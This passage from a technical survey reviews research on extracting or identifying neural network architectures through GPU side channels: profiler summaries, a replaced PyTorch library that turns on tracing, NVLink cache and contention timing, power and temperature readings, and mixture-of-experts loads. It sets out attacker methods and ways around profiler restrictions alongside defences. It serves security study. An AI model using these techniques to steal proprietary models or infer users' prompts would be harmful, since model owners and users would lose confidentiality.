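Random noise averages out over many runs, but a permanent change to the network does not. NeurObfuscator, the tool that Li and colleagues built, changes a network's structure without changing its answers. It can make eight changes:

| Change | How it works |
|---|---|
| Branching | Splits a layer into smaller ones and combines their results |
| Deepening | Inserts a layer that returns its input unchanged |
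| Skipping | Inserts a layer of zero weights and adds its output to the result |
| Layer widening | Duplicates some filters and adjusts the next layer to compensate |
| Kernel widening | Surrounds each filter with zeros, so 3 × 3 becomes 5 × 5 |
| Dummy addition | Adds zeros to the result |
| Selective fusion | Stops the compiler from merging some operations |
| Schedule modification | Changes the tile sizes |

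Each change slows the network. Splitting a convolution in two made it 21% to 27% slower, and inserting a layer of zeros added 70% to 130% to the running time. NeurObfuscator therefore changes only some layers. It picks the changes with a genetic algorithm, which tries random combinations, keeps the best and recombines them. The best combinations cause a simulated attacker many errors while staying close to a time limit chosen by the user.

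On ResNet-18, the tool made the network only 2% slower and raised the attacker's error rate to 2.44, because the attacker's sequence needed 44 corrections to match an original with 18 main operations. In another test, the attacker mistook a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels for one with 207 input and 93 output channels. The relative errors are 143/64 and 35/128, which add up to 2.51.

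These results probably overstate the protection. The algorithm selected changes to mislead a particular group of predictors, and the researchers tested it against the same kind of predictors. Those predictors were also trained only on ordinary networks, so they may have identified the disguised network's structure quite accurately but had no way to recover the original from it.

### Undoing the obfuscation

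In *NeuroUnlock*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) gave the attacker a copy of NeurObfuscator. The attacker runs it on random networks, records the disguised versions and trains a translation model to convert each disguised sequence of layers back into the original. The attack worked because NeurObfuscator tends to disguise similar networks in similar ways.

The translation reduced the average error rate from 0.62 to 0.20 on 200 random networks, and from 0.64 to 0.31 on VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. The attacker needed the obfuscation tool and privileged access to the counters on an RTX 2080 Ti. Ahmadi and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had recovered all dimensions correctly, so they tested the translation of sequences under favourable conditions.

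They then built a more random tool, ReDLock. For each layer, it decides separately whether to apply branching, deepening and skipping, each with a probability of 50%. One layer in eight therefore stays unchanged on average, and one in eight gets all three. ReDLock makes 20 versions of the network and keeps the one that causes a simulated attacker the most errors. The translation model did much worse against it:

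| Tool | Error before translation | Error after translation | Run time compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.62 | 0.20 | 1.37 times |
| ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.60 | 2 times |

The error rates in the table are for random networks, and the run times are averages for the four published networks. NeurObfuscator's overhead of 37% is well above the 2% that Li and colleagues reported, but they used different networks and GPUs and set their own time limit.

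ReDLock's randomness makes the original harder to recover, but at twice the run time, a company would need about twice as many GPUs to serve the same number of requests. A device with spare capacity could handle the slowdown more easily. Ahmadi and colleagues tested ReDLock only against their own translation model, so a stronger model might recover more. They left transformers, the type of network behind current language models, for future work.

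## Identifying a model from a summary profile with EZClone (2023)

EZClone picks a network's name from a list using only a summary profile, which gives totals and averages for a whole run. DeepSniffer instead works out the network's layers from a detailed record of every kernel. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues designed EZClone for someone who can run NVIDIA's profiler on a program, such as a licensed image classifier, but can't inspect the model inside it. In their main test, it identified 36 image classifiers from PyTorch's library without error. When they trained it on profiles from one type of GPU and tested it on another, the best profile classifier was right about three times in four.

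### What the kernel names disclose

An observer can learn a lot before training any classifier, because the profiler lists kernels by name. One common name is volta_sgemm_128x64_tn. "Volta" is a generation of NVIDIA GPUs, "sgemm" is the standard abbreviation for multiplying matrices of 32-bit numbers, and "128x64" appears to be the tile size. Frequent use of such a kernel suggests fully connected layers. Other names refer directly to convolution or batch normalisation.

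The number of times each kernel ran also helps identify the model. In the GoogLeNet profile from the first section, the GPU ran 57 batch normalisations per input, one convolution kernel 37 times, and a Winograd kernel, a type that libraries often use for 3 × 3 filters, 19 times. PyTorch's version of GoogLeNet has 37 convolutions with 1 × 1 filters, 19 with 3 × 3 filters and one with 7 × 7 filters, each followed by batch normalisation. The three kernel names and their counts therefore give a nearly complete list of the network's convolutions, but not their order or number of filters.

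The same approach works on some language models. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up to EZClone, includes part of a profile of the text-analysis model RoBERTa. One matrix-multiplication kernel ran 72 times per input and another ran 24 times. Both counts are multiples of 24, the number of identical blocks in the larger version of RoBERTa.

Anwar and colleagues go further and write that each combination of layer type and size maps to a specific kernel, but their own profile suggests otherwise. Individual runs of volta_sgemm_128x64_tn in RoBERTa took between 81 and 440 microseconds, so the library probably used this kernel for matrices of quite different sizes. The "128x64" in its name is the size of a tile, not of the whole matrix.

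An observer with a trace can narrow this down, because a trace also records how many blocks each kernel launched. If the tiles are 128 columns wide and the output needs 86 of them side by side, the layer has between 10,881 and 11,008 outputs. *VortexSynth* (2026), which describes a way to build small test programs that load a GPU the way a real program does, combines names and launch sizes similarly. It uses a property from a kernel's name only if the measured launch is consistent with it, and it doesn't rely on naming conventions that NVIDIA has not documented.

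### Training a classifier on the totals

EZClone automates this comparison. The attacker first profiles every candidate network with nvprof in summary mode. During each profile, the network processes ten inputs one at a time, because the attacker may not be able to make a sealed program process a batch. The inputs are all zeros, since an image's content doesn't affect the amount of work.

The classifier uses every number in the profile as a feature. For each kernel, the profile lists the number of runs, the total time, its share of all GPU time, and the average, shortest and longest run times. It also lists similar numbers for calls from the CPU to CUDA, plus system readings such as clock speed, temperature and power.

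Networks use different kernels, so many features are missing from some profiles. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues added a yes-or-no feature to record whether each of these was present, and filled in missing values with the average from the other profiles. They then put all the features on a similar scale and trained a classifier to match profiles to network names. During an attack, the attacker profiles the sealed program once and gives the result to the classifier.

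The 36 candidates came from nine families. Many were close relatives, including nine versions of ResNet and eight of VGG. The researchers recorded 50 profiles of each on a Quadro RTX 8000, using 38 for training and 12 for testing. The profiles had 473 features. This table gives the test accuracy of four of the seven classifiers they tried, where random guessing would score 2.8%:

| Features | Random forest | Naive Bayes | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression |
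|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 473 | 100% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 99.1% |
| Kernels only | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| CUDA calls only | 100% | 99.8% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| Presence or absence only | 51.6% | 51.6% | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| System readings only | 60.0% | 42.2% | 47.1% | 30.2% |

(Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results to score each candidate.)

The presence-or-absence row gives the results when an observer knows only which kernels and calls a program uses, without counts or times. The classifiers identified the right network about half the time, and it was among their top five guesses more than 90% of the time.

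The researchers then ranked the kernel features and found that three were enough for several classifiers, including the random forest, to match their earlier accuracy. The three were the total time in a kernel that compares numbers, the average time of a batch-normalisation kernel, and the total time in a convolution kernel. Three numbers can be expected to separate 36 networks if they are precise, because even ten distinguishable values each would allow 1,000 combinations.

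The top three features changed when Anwar and colleagues repeated the ranking with 60 PyTorch networks, including four language models. The new top three were two timings of a matrix-multiplication kernel and one timing of a kernel that combines partial results. The best features evidently depend on the candidate list and the software version.

Most of the classifiers also needed only one training profile per candidate network. Each profile takes about 45 seconds to record, so an attacker can profile all 36 candidates in about 27 minutes, compared with 17 hours for the full training set.

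The training and test profiles came from the same trained networks on the same idle machine, so the perfect score mainly shows that a network's profile hardly changes from one run to the next.

The system readings deserve particular caution. The random forest was 100% accurate on its training profiles but only 60% accurate on the test profiles, a gap that O'Brien Weiss and colleagues attribute to spurious correlations. A chip's temperature, for example, depends partly on what it was doing a few minutes earlier.

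Still, 60% is far above chance, and ordinary users can normally see such readings without a profiler. In *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (2022), Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues identified a network's family from memory, CPU and GPU usage that any user of the device could read. Anwar and colleagues list that attack's accuracy as 99%, with 20 candidates.

### New weights, fewer classes and pruning

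A company that uses a standard network usually trains it on its own data, so its weights differ from the attacker's copy. It may also change the last layer to sort images into a different number of classes. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues tested this situation by training their classifiers on networks with 1,000 output classes and attacking versions trained on a different set of images with 10 classes.

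They also attacked networks after pruning, which removes the least important weights to make a network smaller. Here they removed half. In a third test, they prepared the attack on one GPU and carried it out on another, a Tesla T4. The table gives the accuracy for all three:

| Test | Random forest | Naive Bayes | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights and classes, 3 features | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 41.6% |
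| New weights and classes, 25 features | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New weights and classes, 230 features | 100% | 66.6% | 83.3% | 55.5% |
| Pruned, 25 features | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| From RTX 8000 to T4, 25 features | 41.7% | 72.2% | 36.1% | 33.3% |
| From T4 to RTX 8000, 25 features | 44.4% | 75.0% | 27.8% | 27.8% |

The new weights made almost no difference, because they don't change the amount of arithmetic. The new last layer affected some classifiers when they used all 230 kernel features that don't involve moving memory. A layer with 10 outputs is much smaller than one with 1,000, which changes the readings of some kernels. Using only the best 25 features largely avoided this problem.

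The scores in the table are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests one test profile for each network. A score of 97.2% would then mean a single mistake.

The pruning result applies only to pruning that sets individual weights to zero. PyTorch still multiplies by those zeros, so the GPU does the same work as before. Removing whole filters would change the dimensions of the layers and therefore the profile, but EZClone didn't test this.

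### Another GPU or framework

The drop between GPUs was large even though the RTX 8000 and the T4 belong to the same generation. All 25 kernels appeared on both, but their running times differed. In the two published GoogLeNet profiles, for example, the Winograd kernel ran 19 times per input on each GPU, but its total time for ten inputs was 5.50 milliseconds on the RTX 8000 and 13.94 on the T4. If a classifier relies on times, the second GPU's readings will differ from those it was trained on. The two machines in the EZClone test also had different versions of CUDA, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the hardware.

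Naive Bayes transferred best, with accuracies of 72% and 75%, and it identified the right family 97% of the time in both directions. But an attacker might not have chosen it, because the random forest was at least as accurate in every test on the original GPU. The random forest's accuracy fell to 42% on the T4.

Changing the framework causes a similar problem. Anwar and colleagues found that TensorFlow and PyTorch use largely different kernels for the same networks. Naive Bayes was 58% accurate when trained on PyTorch profiles and tested on TensorFlow ones, but a random forest trained on profiles from both frameworks was right every time. Switching frameworks therefore gives a company little protection from an attacker who trains on profiles from both.

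### Why hiding the order of events does not help

Several defences proposed against earlier attacks are meant to hide when each kernel ran. A defender might run independent parts of a network in a different order each time or reduce the precision of the timestamps. These measures can disrupt an attack like DeepSniffer's, which depends on the sequence of kernels, but they do little against EZClone because it doesn't use that sequence.

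Suppose a network runs a 30-microsecond convolution, a 5-microsecond ReLU and a 50-microsecond convolution. The summary shows two convolutions totaling 80 microseconds and averaging 40. Running the three kernels in any other order gives the same numbers. Pauses between the kernels don't change them either, because the profiler times each kernel from its start to its end.

Rounding also affects totals less than the times of individual runs. The main convolution kernel in the GoogLeNet profile took about 35 microseconds per run, which would round to zero at the nearest millisecond, while its total of 12.80 milliseconds would round to 13.

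A defender has to change the totals themselves, for example by adding kernels whose results the program throws away. In *A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs*, a thesis on EZClone, O'Brien Weiss (2023) reports that carefully placed dummy work of this kind lowers the attack's success rate. But it slows every request, and if the program always adds the same dummy kernels, an attacker can add them to the candidates before profiling. Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend varying the dummy work from run to run, but they didn't test this. An attacker who can run the program hundreds of times could look for the lowest count of each kernel, which would be close to the real count.

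### Networks outside the list

Like TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, EZClone would give even a completely new design the name of a network on its list.

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, because published networks are the best available and companies have good reason to use them. That is plausible for ordinary image classification, but less so for companies whose designs are trade secrets, which have the most to lose from this kind of attack.

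The list also needs regular updates. PyTorch had already added more image classifiers by the time the EZClone paper appeared. Anwar and colleagues extended the list to 90 entries, although 24 networks appear twice, once for each framework. They also describe their attack as fully accurate on "modified" architectures, but besides pruning, they changed only the final layers and the number of classes. Neither paper tests the classifier on other changes a company might make, such as adding layers in the middle of a network or making all the layers a little wider.

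### Who can run the profiler

The attacker has to profile the victim program itself, which rules out a stranger who merely shares the GPU. O’Brien Weiss and colleagues name three situations in which someone can do this:

- A customer runs licensed software on their own computer, where they have administrator rights.
- An administrator looks after an edge device, meaning a computer that runs the network where the data arises, such as in a factory or a shop.
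- Somebody has lifted NVIDIA's restriction on the profiler, so any user can run it.

Like the edge-device administrator, the staff who operate a company's servers may have full rights on a machine without being allowed to see the model on it.

The owner of a device isn't always able to profile the model running on it. *Hermes Attack* (2020), which describes the PCIe attack mentioned earlier, lists smart devices, self-driving vehicles and surveillance equipment as places where companies deploy their models on hardware that other people possess. On NVIDIA's platforms for such devices, profiling requires root access, which the buyer of a car normally doesn't have. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues point out that someone who can record the PCIe traffic could get the equivalent of a profile without administrator rights.

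The need for administrator rights, which the EZClone paper describes as nvprof's biggest drawback, may be less of an obstacle than that suggests. Kernel names, counts and times come from tracing, not from the performance counters. NVIDIA's *Limitations*, a page of notes on CUPTI, says that since CUDA 10.2 ordinary users can trace programs on desktop platforms even when they can't access the counters. NVIDIA gives the same rule for its Visual Profiler, and adds that in version 10.1 ordinary users could neither trace nor profile. The researchers used nvprof 10.2, so an ordinary user who could start the victim program could probably have collected the features EZClone needs most, even with the counters restricted.

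Anwar and colleagues assume an attacker with an ordinary account. They argue that some cloud platforms allow profiling by default and that users can sometimes run older CUDA tools inside a container, but they don't claim this works everywhere.

Other programs running on the GPU can spoil the profile. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues made sure nothing else was running. NVIDIA warns that if the GPU interrupts a kernel to run another program, the kernel's measured duration includes the wait. All three of EZClone's best features are times, so they would be wrong on a busy GPU, though the number of runs would stay the same. A customer at home can close other programs, but an administrator of a busy server would have to wait for a quiet moment or copy the program to another machine.

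NVIDIA has since discontinued the Visual Profiler with CUDA 13.0 and recommends Nsight Systems and Nsight Compute instead. This doesn't remove the leak, because VortexSynth obtained kernel names, total times and launch sizes from the Nsight tools in 2026.

### A full description from PyTorch's own profiler

The EZClone paper describes a second attack, which needs neither a candidate list nor a classifier. It exploits PyTorch's built-in profiler, which helps developers find slow operations. According to PyTorch's *torch.profiler* (2020), the profiler can show the operations a model performs, the shapes of their inputs and the kernels that run on the GPU.

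Many programs load PyTorch from a separate file when they start. The attacker replaces that file with a copy that works identically but has the profiler switched on. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues say this takes a change to one line of code. Even if the model is encrypted on disk, PyTorch writes a trace of every operation in order when the program runs the model.

The researchers worked out which kernels each type of PyTorch layer produces and how the trace records the layer's settings. They then wrote a parser that reads the trace and generates PyTorch code for the same architecture. They report that it reconstructed all of PyTorch's vision models.

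This observer has a much easier task than DeepSniffer's. The trace directly records settings such as the size and number of filters in ResNet18's first layer, which Hu and colleagues had to guess from memory traffic alone. Optional features described in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.profiler.profiler* can also save the file and line number behind each operation, as well as the hierarchy of modules, the named building blocks from which a developer assembles a network.

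The paper gives little evidence for the parser. It reports the result in one sentence and mentions no test on a network from outside PyTorch's library. A layer type missing from the researchers' mapping would presumably need a new entry. But there is little reason to doubt that the parser works on ordinary layers, because it translates PyTorch's own records instead of inferring the layers from noisy measurements.

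NVIDIA's restriction would not stop this attack, because the operations and their shapes are available in PyTorch before it launches anything on the GPU. A company can make PyTorch harder to replace by building it into the program or by checking the library file before loading it. A customer with full control of the computer can still try to remove the check.

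## Reading the traffic between GPUs (2023 and 2025)

Large language models often don't fit in one GPU's memory, so operators split them across several GPUs joined by fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. The GPUs then exchange intermediate results many times per request. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues used such a link to time accesses to another GPU's cache and found signs of how many neurons a small network had. In *NVBleed*, Zhang and colleagues measured traffic on the link itself and used it to tell 18 applications apart. Neither team recovered the layers of a model spread over several GPUs.

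### What a divided model sends over the links

Operators can divide the work in several ways. Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices, so every GPU computes part of every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers. Data parallelism, which is common in training, gives each GPU a full copy of the model and different examples to learn from.

Each method produces different traffic. Suppose two GPUs share a language model with 32 identical blocks, and each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a fully connected part. As in the first section's example, the model processes 32 tokens and represents each as 4,096 16-bit numbers. In an idealised system, the first GPU sends this to the second:

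| Division | What crosses the link | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial sums, twice per block | 64 transfers of 262,144 bytes per pass |
| Pipeline | The output of block 16 | 1 transfer of 262,144 bytes per pass |
| Data (training) | One correction for each weight | 2 bytes per weight per training step |

An observer who sees 64 equal bursts could infer that the operator uses tensor parallelism and that the model has 32 blocks. The size of a burst gives only the number of tokens times the length of each list, so 64 tokens of 2,048 numbers produce the same size as 32 tokens of 4,096. But when the model is writing a reply for a single user, it processes one new token at a time. At 2 bytes per number, a burst of 8,192 bytes then means the list has 4,096 numbers.

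Other dimensions never appear in the traffic. The fully connected layer in the example has 11,008 outputs, but under tensor parallelism each GPU keeps 5,504 of them and sends only the sums it later computes from them. The observer would have to estimate the number of outputs from the pauses between bursts. Data parallelism reveals the total number of weights but not how they are arranged in layers.

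Real traffic is messier, because communication libraries split transfers and overlap them with computation. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sublayers, the traffic also depends on the text.

### Timing another GPU's cache

Dutta and colleagues ran their victim on one GPU, and the spy used the link only to reach that GPU's cache, so they did not measure this kind of traffic. They used a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight Tesla P100 GPUs, and found similar access times on a machine with V100s.

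When a program on one NVIDIA GPU, B, reads memory that belongs to another, A, the data goes into A's L2 cache and not B's. The attack depends on this, because it lets a spy on B reserve memory on A, read it over NVLink and occupy part of A's cache without running a kernel there. In one test, a remote read took about 630 clock cycles if the data was still in the cache and about 950 if it wasn't.

The P100's L2 cache has 2,048 sets, each holding 16 lines of 128 bytes. The spy finds 16 addresses that fall into the same set, reads them to fill it, waits, and reads them again. A slow read suggests that the victim has used that set since the first read. Two of the researchers behind the 2023 attack, Hoda Naghibijouybari and Nael Abu-Ghazaleh, were on the 2018 team that had considered this method impractical on a GPU. The spy runs on a second GPU and stores its measurements there, so they don't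 disturb the cache it is watching.

Repeating this for many sets produces a picture of cache misses over time, which the researchers call a memorygram. They trained an image classifier on memorygrams of six sample programs from NVIDIA, including matrix multiplication and a histogram. The classifier identified the correct program in 99.91% of 7,200 test recordings, compared with 17% for random guessing.

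The neural-network test was much smaller. The victim was a PyTorch network with one hidden layer, which was learning to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers tried four sizes for that layer and watched 1,024 cache sets:

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Average misses |
|---|---|
| 64 | 5,653 |
| 128 | 6,846 |
| 256 | 8,744 |
| 512 | 10,197 |

The averages rise with layer size, but Dutta and colleagues give no accuracy rate for this test and don't report how much the counts vary between runs. Even a perfect attack would only have picked one of four known sizes, which is two bits. Distinguishing closer sizes would be harder, because each extra neuron between 256 and 512 adds fewer than six misses on average. A layer of 300 neurons would cause about 3% more misses than one of 256. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) say in the preprint of *Spy in the GPU-box* that they had time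 to demonstrate "only the principles of the attack".

The spy also needs permission to reserve memory on the victim's GPU. Giving each user one GPU and hiding the others would prevent this, but a job that needs several GPUs must be able to access all of them. MIG was not an alternative because NVIDIA did not support it for such jobs at the time.

### Contention on the link itself

Dutta and colleagues suggested at the end of their paper that a spy might detect contention on NVLink, perhaps with help from performance counters. Four of them took part in the work that followed. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) began with timing alone on two V100s. A small transfer between the GPUs took about 28,000 clock cycles when the link was idle and 68,000 when another program was sending 1.25 MB across it. Two cooperating programs could use this difference to pass 45,500 bits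 per second, with a 3.2% error rate.

The team then had a spy program repeatedly fetch data over the link while one of four molecular simulations ran. The spy's timing pattern looked different for each simulation, but the researchers had not yet trained a classifier. The machine had only two GPUs, and a simulation that sends data between them must use both, so the spy's kernel shared a GPU with part of the simulation. Some of the delay may therefore have come from waiting for a turn on that GPU rather than from the link.

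*NVBleed* added the classifier and a second source of information, a set of 14 NVLink performance counters, one of which records the total data received. Some of these counters include every program's traffic, so the spy can subtract the data it sent itself to measure the victim's traffic directly. Timings measure that traffic only indirectly, since the same delay could come from one large transfer or several small ones.

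Zhang and colleagues tried to identify 18 applications, first from timings alone and then from timings and counters together. Eight of the applications were physics simulations and ten were neural networks, all small or old by current standards. The best F1 score was 97.78%, and random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In another test, the spy identified which 3D character the graphics program Blender was drawing on several GPUs, with an F1 score of up to 91.56%.

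These results show that link traffic differs enough between programs to identify them. For neural networks, they cover only predicting the architecture from a very short list of candidates. Zhang and colleagues left recovering layer settings to future work, so the inferences in the example above are plausible but untested.

Rebuilding a large model's layers would also require much finer measurements. In the example, one burst is 262,144 bytes, about a fifth of what the sender in *Beyond the Bridge* transmitted for each 1 bit. A single timed transfer took roughly 20 microseconds even on a quiet link, and a fast link could carry the whole burst in less time. The spy might miss some bursts or merge neighbouring ones, and so miscount the blocks. It could fill the gaps by comparing many passes, as other spies have done with training steps, but only if the passes were alike, and a busy service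 processes a changing mixture of requests.

### The test between virtual machines

*NVBleed* also reports a leak between virtual machines on Google's cloud. The researchers rented one Google instance and created two virtual machines inside it, one for the spy and one for the victim. The spy identified Blender characters with F1 scores above 88%.

The experiment shows that running in separate virtual machines does not prevent contention on a shared link. It does not show that Google would place two customers on such a link, because the researchers controlled both machines and set up the sharing themselves. They also did not repeat the test on neural networks, so they did not show that a model can be identified from another virtual machine.

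### Rights to the link counters

A user can time a transfer without special privileges, but NVIDIA's restriction on the profiler also covers the NVLink counters. An ordinary user with a current driver and the default setting would therefore have to rely on timing.

Zhang and colleagues discuss getting around the restriction by installing an older driver, as *Leaky DNN* did. A customer who administers a virtual machine may be able to do this, but a student with an ordinary account on a university server can't. The method also stops working as older GPUs are replaced by ones like the A100, released in 2020, which needs a driver from after NVIDIA introduced the restriction.

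*NVBleed* considers tighter control of the counters and a less precise clock as defences. A coarse clock would hide short bursts, but probably not heavy traffic. If the clock advanced only once per millisecond, the spy could time 100 transfers together. Based on the figures in *Beyond the Bridge*, these would take about 1.9 milliseconds on a quiet link and 4.6 on a busy one at 1.5 GHz, so the spy could still tell the two apart. The spy would lose detail within those few milliseconds, which matters more for finding layers than for identifying an application.

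### NVIDIA's answer and newer servers

*NVBleed* reports no reply from NVIDIA or Google. NVIDIA did answer three of the *NVBleed* researchers about a later finding, described in *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026). *PAGE404* studied the GH200, a module that joins a CPU and a GPU through a version of NVLink and moves frequently used data from the CPU's memory to the GPU's. A spy in one MIG partition could measure the delays that a program in another partition caused in these moves, and use them to tell several language models apart with around 90% accuracy.

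NVIDIA acknowledged the finding but did not consider it a security issue. It described the leak as coarse-grained and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues respond that their attack does not require a shared link, because the two programs share the GPU's counter hardware and the driver.

NVIDIA's point about tenants is more relevant to *NVBleed*, because that attack requires a shared link. If cloud companies never let two customers share a link, the attack cannot work between them. It could still work between users of a research cluster or teams in one company, whom an operator may trust.

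In newer servers, GPUs communicate through central switch chips called NVSwitches. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes a server with eight B300 GPUs behind two such switches. The operator can divide it among customers who use confidential computing, giving each a partition of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Customers in different partitions use different GPUs but may send traffic through the same switch. It is unclear whether they could detect each other through the switch, because *NVBleed* tested only direct links and left switches to future work.

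NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt traffic between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, on four B200s, encryption reduced bandwidth by about 10% to 18% and raised the delay for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. As with encrypted memory, the amount and timing of the data stay visible, and a spy measures both through contention.

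### Contention without a shared link

Two GPUs can interfere with each other even if no NVLink connects them, because both may use the computer's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), Song, Cao and colleagues ran a spy on one GPU that timed reads from its own buffer in that memory, without needing performance counters. The spy's reads slowed down when a victim on another GPU wrote to main memory.

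The delay depended mostly on how many different pages of memory the victim used. With the victim's traffic constant at 4 GB per second, reusing a small area of memory had little effect, while writing across a large area slowed the spy's reads by about 80 nanoseconds. This is probably because the computer must look up the physical location of each new page, and these lookups compete with the spy's reads.

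Song and colleagues attacked five language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The models kept part of their data in main memory and wrote to it steadily while they generated text. The spy used the duration of the slowdown to rank the replies by length, with a correlation of 0.99. But the full attack worked on only about two-thirds of newly started victims, because the spy sometimes failed to separate one request from the next. A production system that wrote to memory in short bursts did not leak measurably.

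The attack reveals how long a model ran, but not the number or width of its layers. An operator can largely prevent it by placing customers on GPUs whose traffic goes through different memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to main memory. In the researchers' test on a two-processor server, the spy's reads slowed by hundreds of nanoseconds when the victim used the same controller, and changed by less than one nanosecond when the victim used the other.

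## Leaks from language models and agents (2025 and 2026)

Earlier experiments mostly attacked image classifiers. Language models are usually transformers, which repeat the same kind of block many times and whose workload depends on the text. Since 2025, researchers have identified families of transformers from a GPU's power and temperature, inferred illnesses mentioned in prompts, and worked out whether an AI agent had to ask for approval before acting. Only the power and temperature attack reveals anything about an unknown architecture. None of the three teams tried its attack on a production service, where one GPU processes many users' requests together.

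### What repeated blocks reveal

In most transformers, every block has the same dimensions, so one good measurement of a block gives the dimensions of all of them, and the number of repetitions gives the depth. This is why the kernel counts in RoBERTa's profile were multiples of 24. In an image classifier such as ResNet, the layers change size from one stage to the next, so an attacker has to measure each stage.

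Coarse readings such as average power can't separate a model's depth from its width. In a standard transformer that represents each token as a list of d numbers, each block has about 12 × d² weights, with 4 × d² in the attention part and 8 × d² in the fully connected part. A model with 24 blocks and d = 2,048 therefore has about 1.21 billion weights in its blocks, as does a model with 96 blocks and d = 1,024. Both need roughly the same arithmetic and memory traffic for each token, so an observer needs a trace fine enough to count the blocks to tell them apart.

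The number of attention heads is harder to infer. Each head runs the attention calculation in parallel on its own slice of the list of numbers that represents a token. Comparing n tokens with one another takes about 2 × n² × d operations, where d is the length of that list, so a model with d = 4,096 needs about the same number of operations with 32 heads of 128 numbers as with 64 heads of 64. Doubling the number of heads doubles the number of comparison scores, but fused attention kernels keep those scores inside the chip, where a DRAM counter can't record them.

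The text also affects the readings. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes its reply one token at a time (decoding). An observer who doesn't know the lengths of the prompt and reply could mistake a long conversation for a large model.

### Power and temperature in Energon

Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, identified transformers from power and temperature readings that ordinary users can get from nvidia-smi. They began with a GTX 1660 Ti laptop GPU running small translation models. Power rose slightly while the encoder read the sentence, then climbed in steps as the decoder wrote the translation. Models with more layers produced more steps. A convolutional network, by contrast, drew a steady 27.5 watts.

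The main experiments used an A40, a data-centre GPU. For each model, the researchers made 100 recordings of 120 seconds at seven readings per second, while the model processed inputs continuously. They let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording. A small convolutional network then learned to match the recordings to these families:

| Type | Family | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Language | T5 | T5 small, base, large and 3B |
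| Language | Meta | NLLB-200 with 600 million and 1.3 billion weights |
| Language | MarianMT | An English–French translation model |
| Language | Google | MADLAD-400 3B |
| Vision | Meta | DeiT tiny, small and base |
| Vision | Google | ViT base and large |
| Vision | Microsoft | Swin tiny and base |
| Vision | Apple | MobileViT small |

Chaudhuri and colleagues report accuracies of 95.00% for identifying language model families and 91.25% for vision model families, but these are the best results from five rounds of cross-validation. The averages were 89% and 84.75%. Half of the language models belong to the T5 family, so always answering "T5" would be right 50% of the time. Always answering "Meta" for the vision models would be right 37.5% of the time.

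Once they knew the family, the researchers identified the number of heads in the T5 models and the number of layers in the Meta language models with 100% accuracy, but both tests had few possible answers. The four T5 models have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, so identifying the number of heads only required telling apart four models of very different sizes, which the classifier could have done from total power alone. The Meta test included only two models.

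The team also built nine models, which provide a better test because three of them have 12 layers but different numbers of heads. The classifier always got the number of heads right. Among the models with 16 heads, it identified the number of layers (12, 24, 32 or 48) with 96.25% accuracy. The attack did not recover the length of the token lists or the width of the fully connected part. Because it could only give answers that appeared in its training data, it is architecture prediction, even though the answers describe parts of the design.

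The researchers assume that the spy and the victim use separate MIG instances of one GPU, and that the spy can still read the sensors for the whole board. The experiments did not test that arrangement because they used the A40, which does not support MIG. The researchers did run other programs alongside the victim. With a matrix multiplication in the background, the average accuracy for language families was 89.25%, about the same as without it.

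NVIDIA replied that operators should turn off telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing and MIG, and that it was evaluating how much telemetry it could safely expose. *Energon* proposes restricting the power and temperature sensors to administrators and leaving only key readings, such as utilisation and memory use, open to everyone.

Each victim in *Energon* repeated one kind of task without pause, so the recordings contain none of the variation of a real service. The GH200 attack by Nazaraliyev and colleagues gives some idea of how well recordings transfer between machines. Their classifier distinguished 20 language models with 94% accuracy when they trained and tested it on recordings from the same system. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained it on recordings from a machine at the research facility CloudLab and tested it on those from one at the cloud company Lambda,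 still far above the 5% expected from guessing. That test relied on the burst of activity when the victim loads its model, so a service that loads a model once and runs it for weeks would give a spy few such opportunities.

### Which experts a prompt uses

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router chooses which sub-networks, called experts, process each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and uses six per layer for each token. The choice depends on the token and its context, so the pattern of expert use carries information about the text.

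In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this pattern on an RTX A6000. During prefill, the software they used gathers the prompt's tokens by expert and runs the experts one after another. Each expert launches a particular kernel once, with a thread count that grows with the number of tokens it receives. A prompt of 50 tokens produces 300 assignments in a layer, or 4.7 per expert on average, but one expert may receive 20 tokens and another none. The spy read the thread counts with Nsight, and they had a correlation of 0.993 with the true loads.

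Prompts about different subjects load different experts. Ding and colleagues found that 353 of the model's 1,664 experts had significantly different loads between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia. Between liver cancer and colon cancer, the number was 85.

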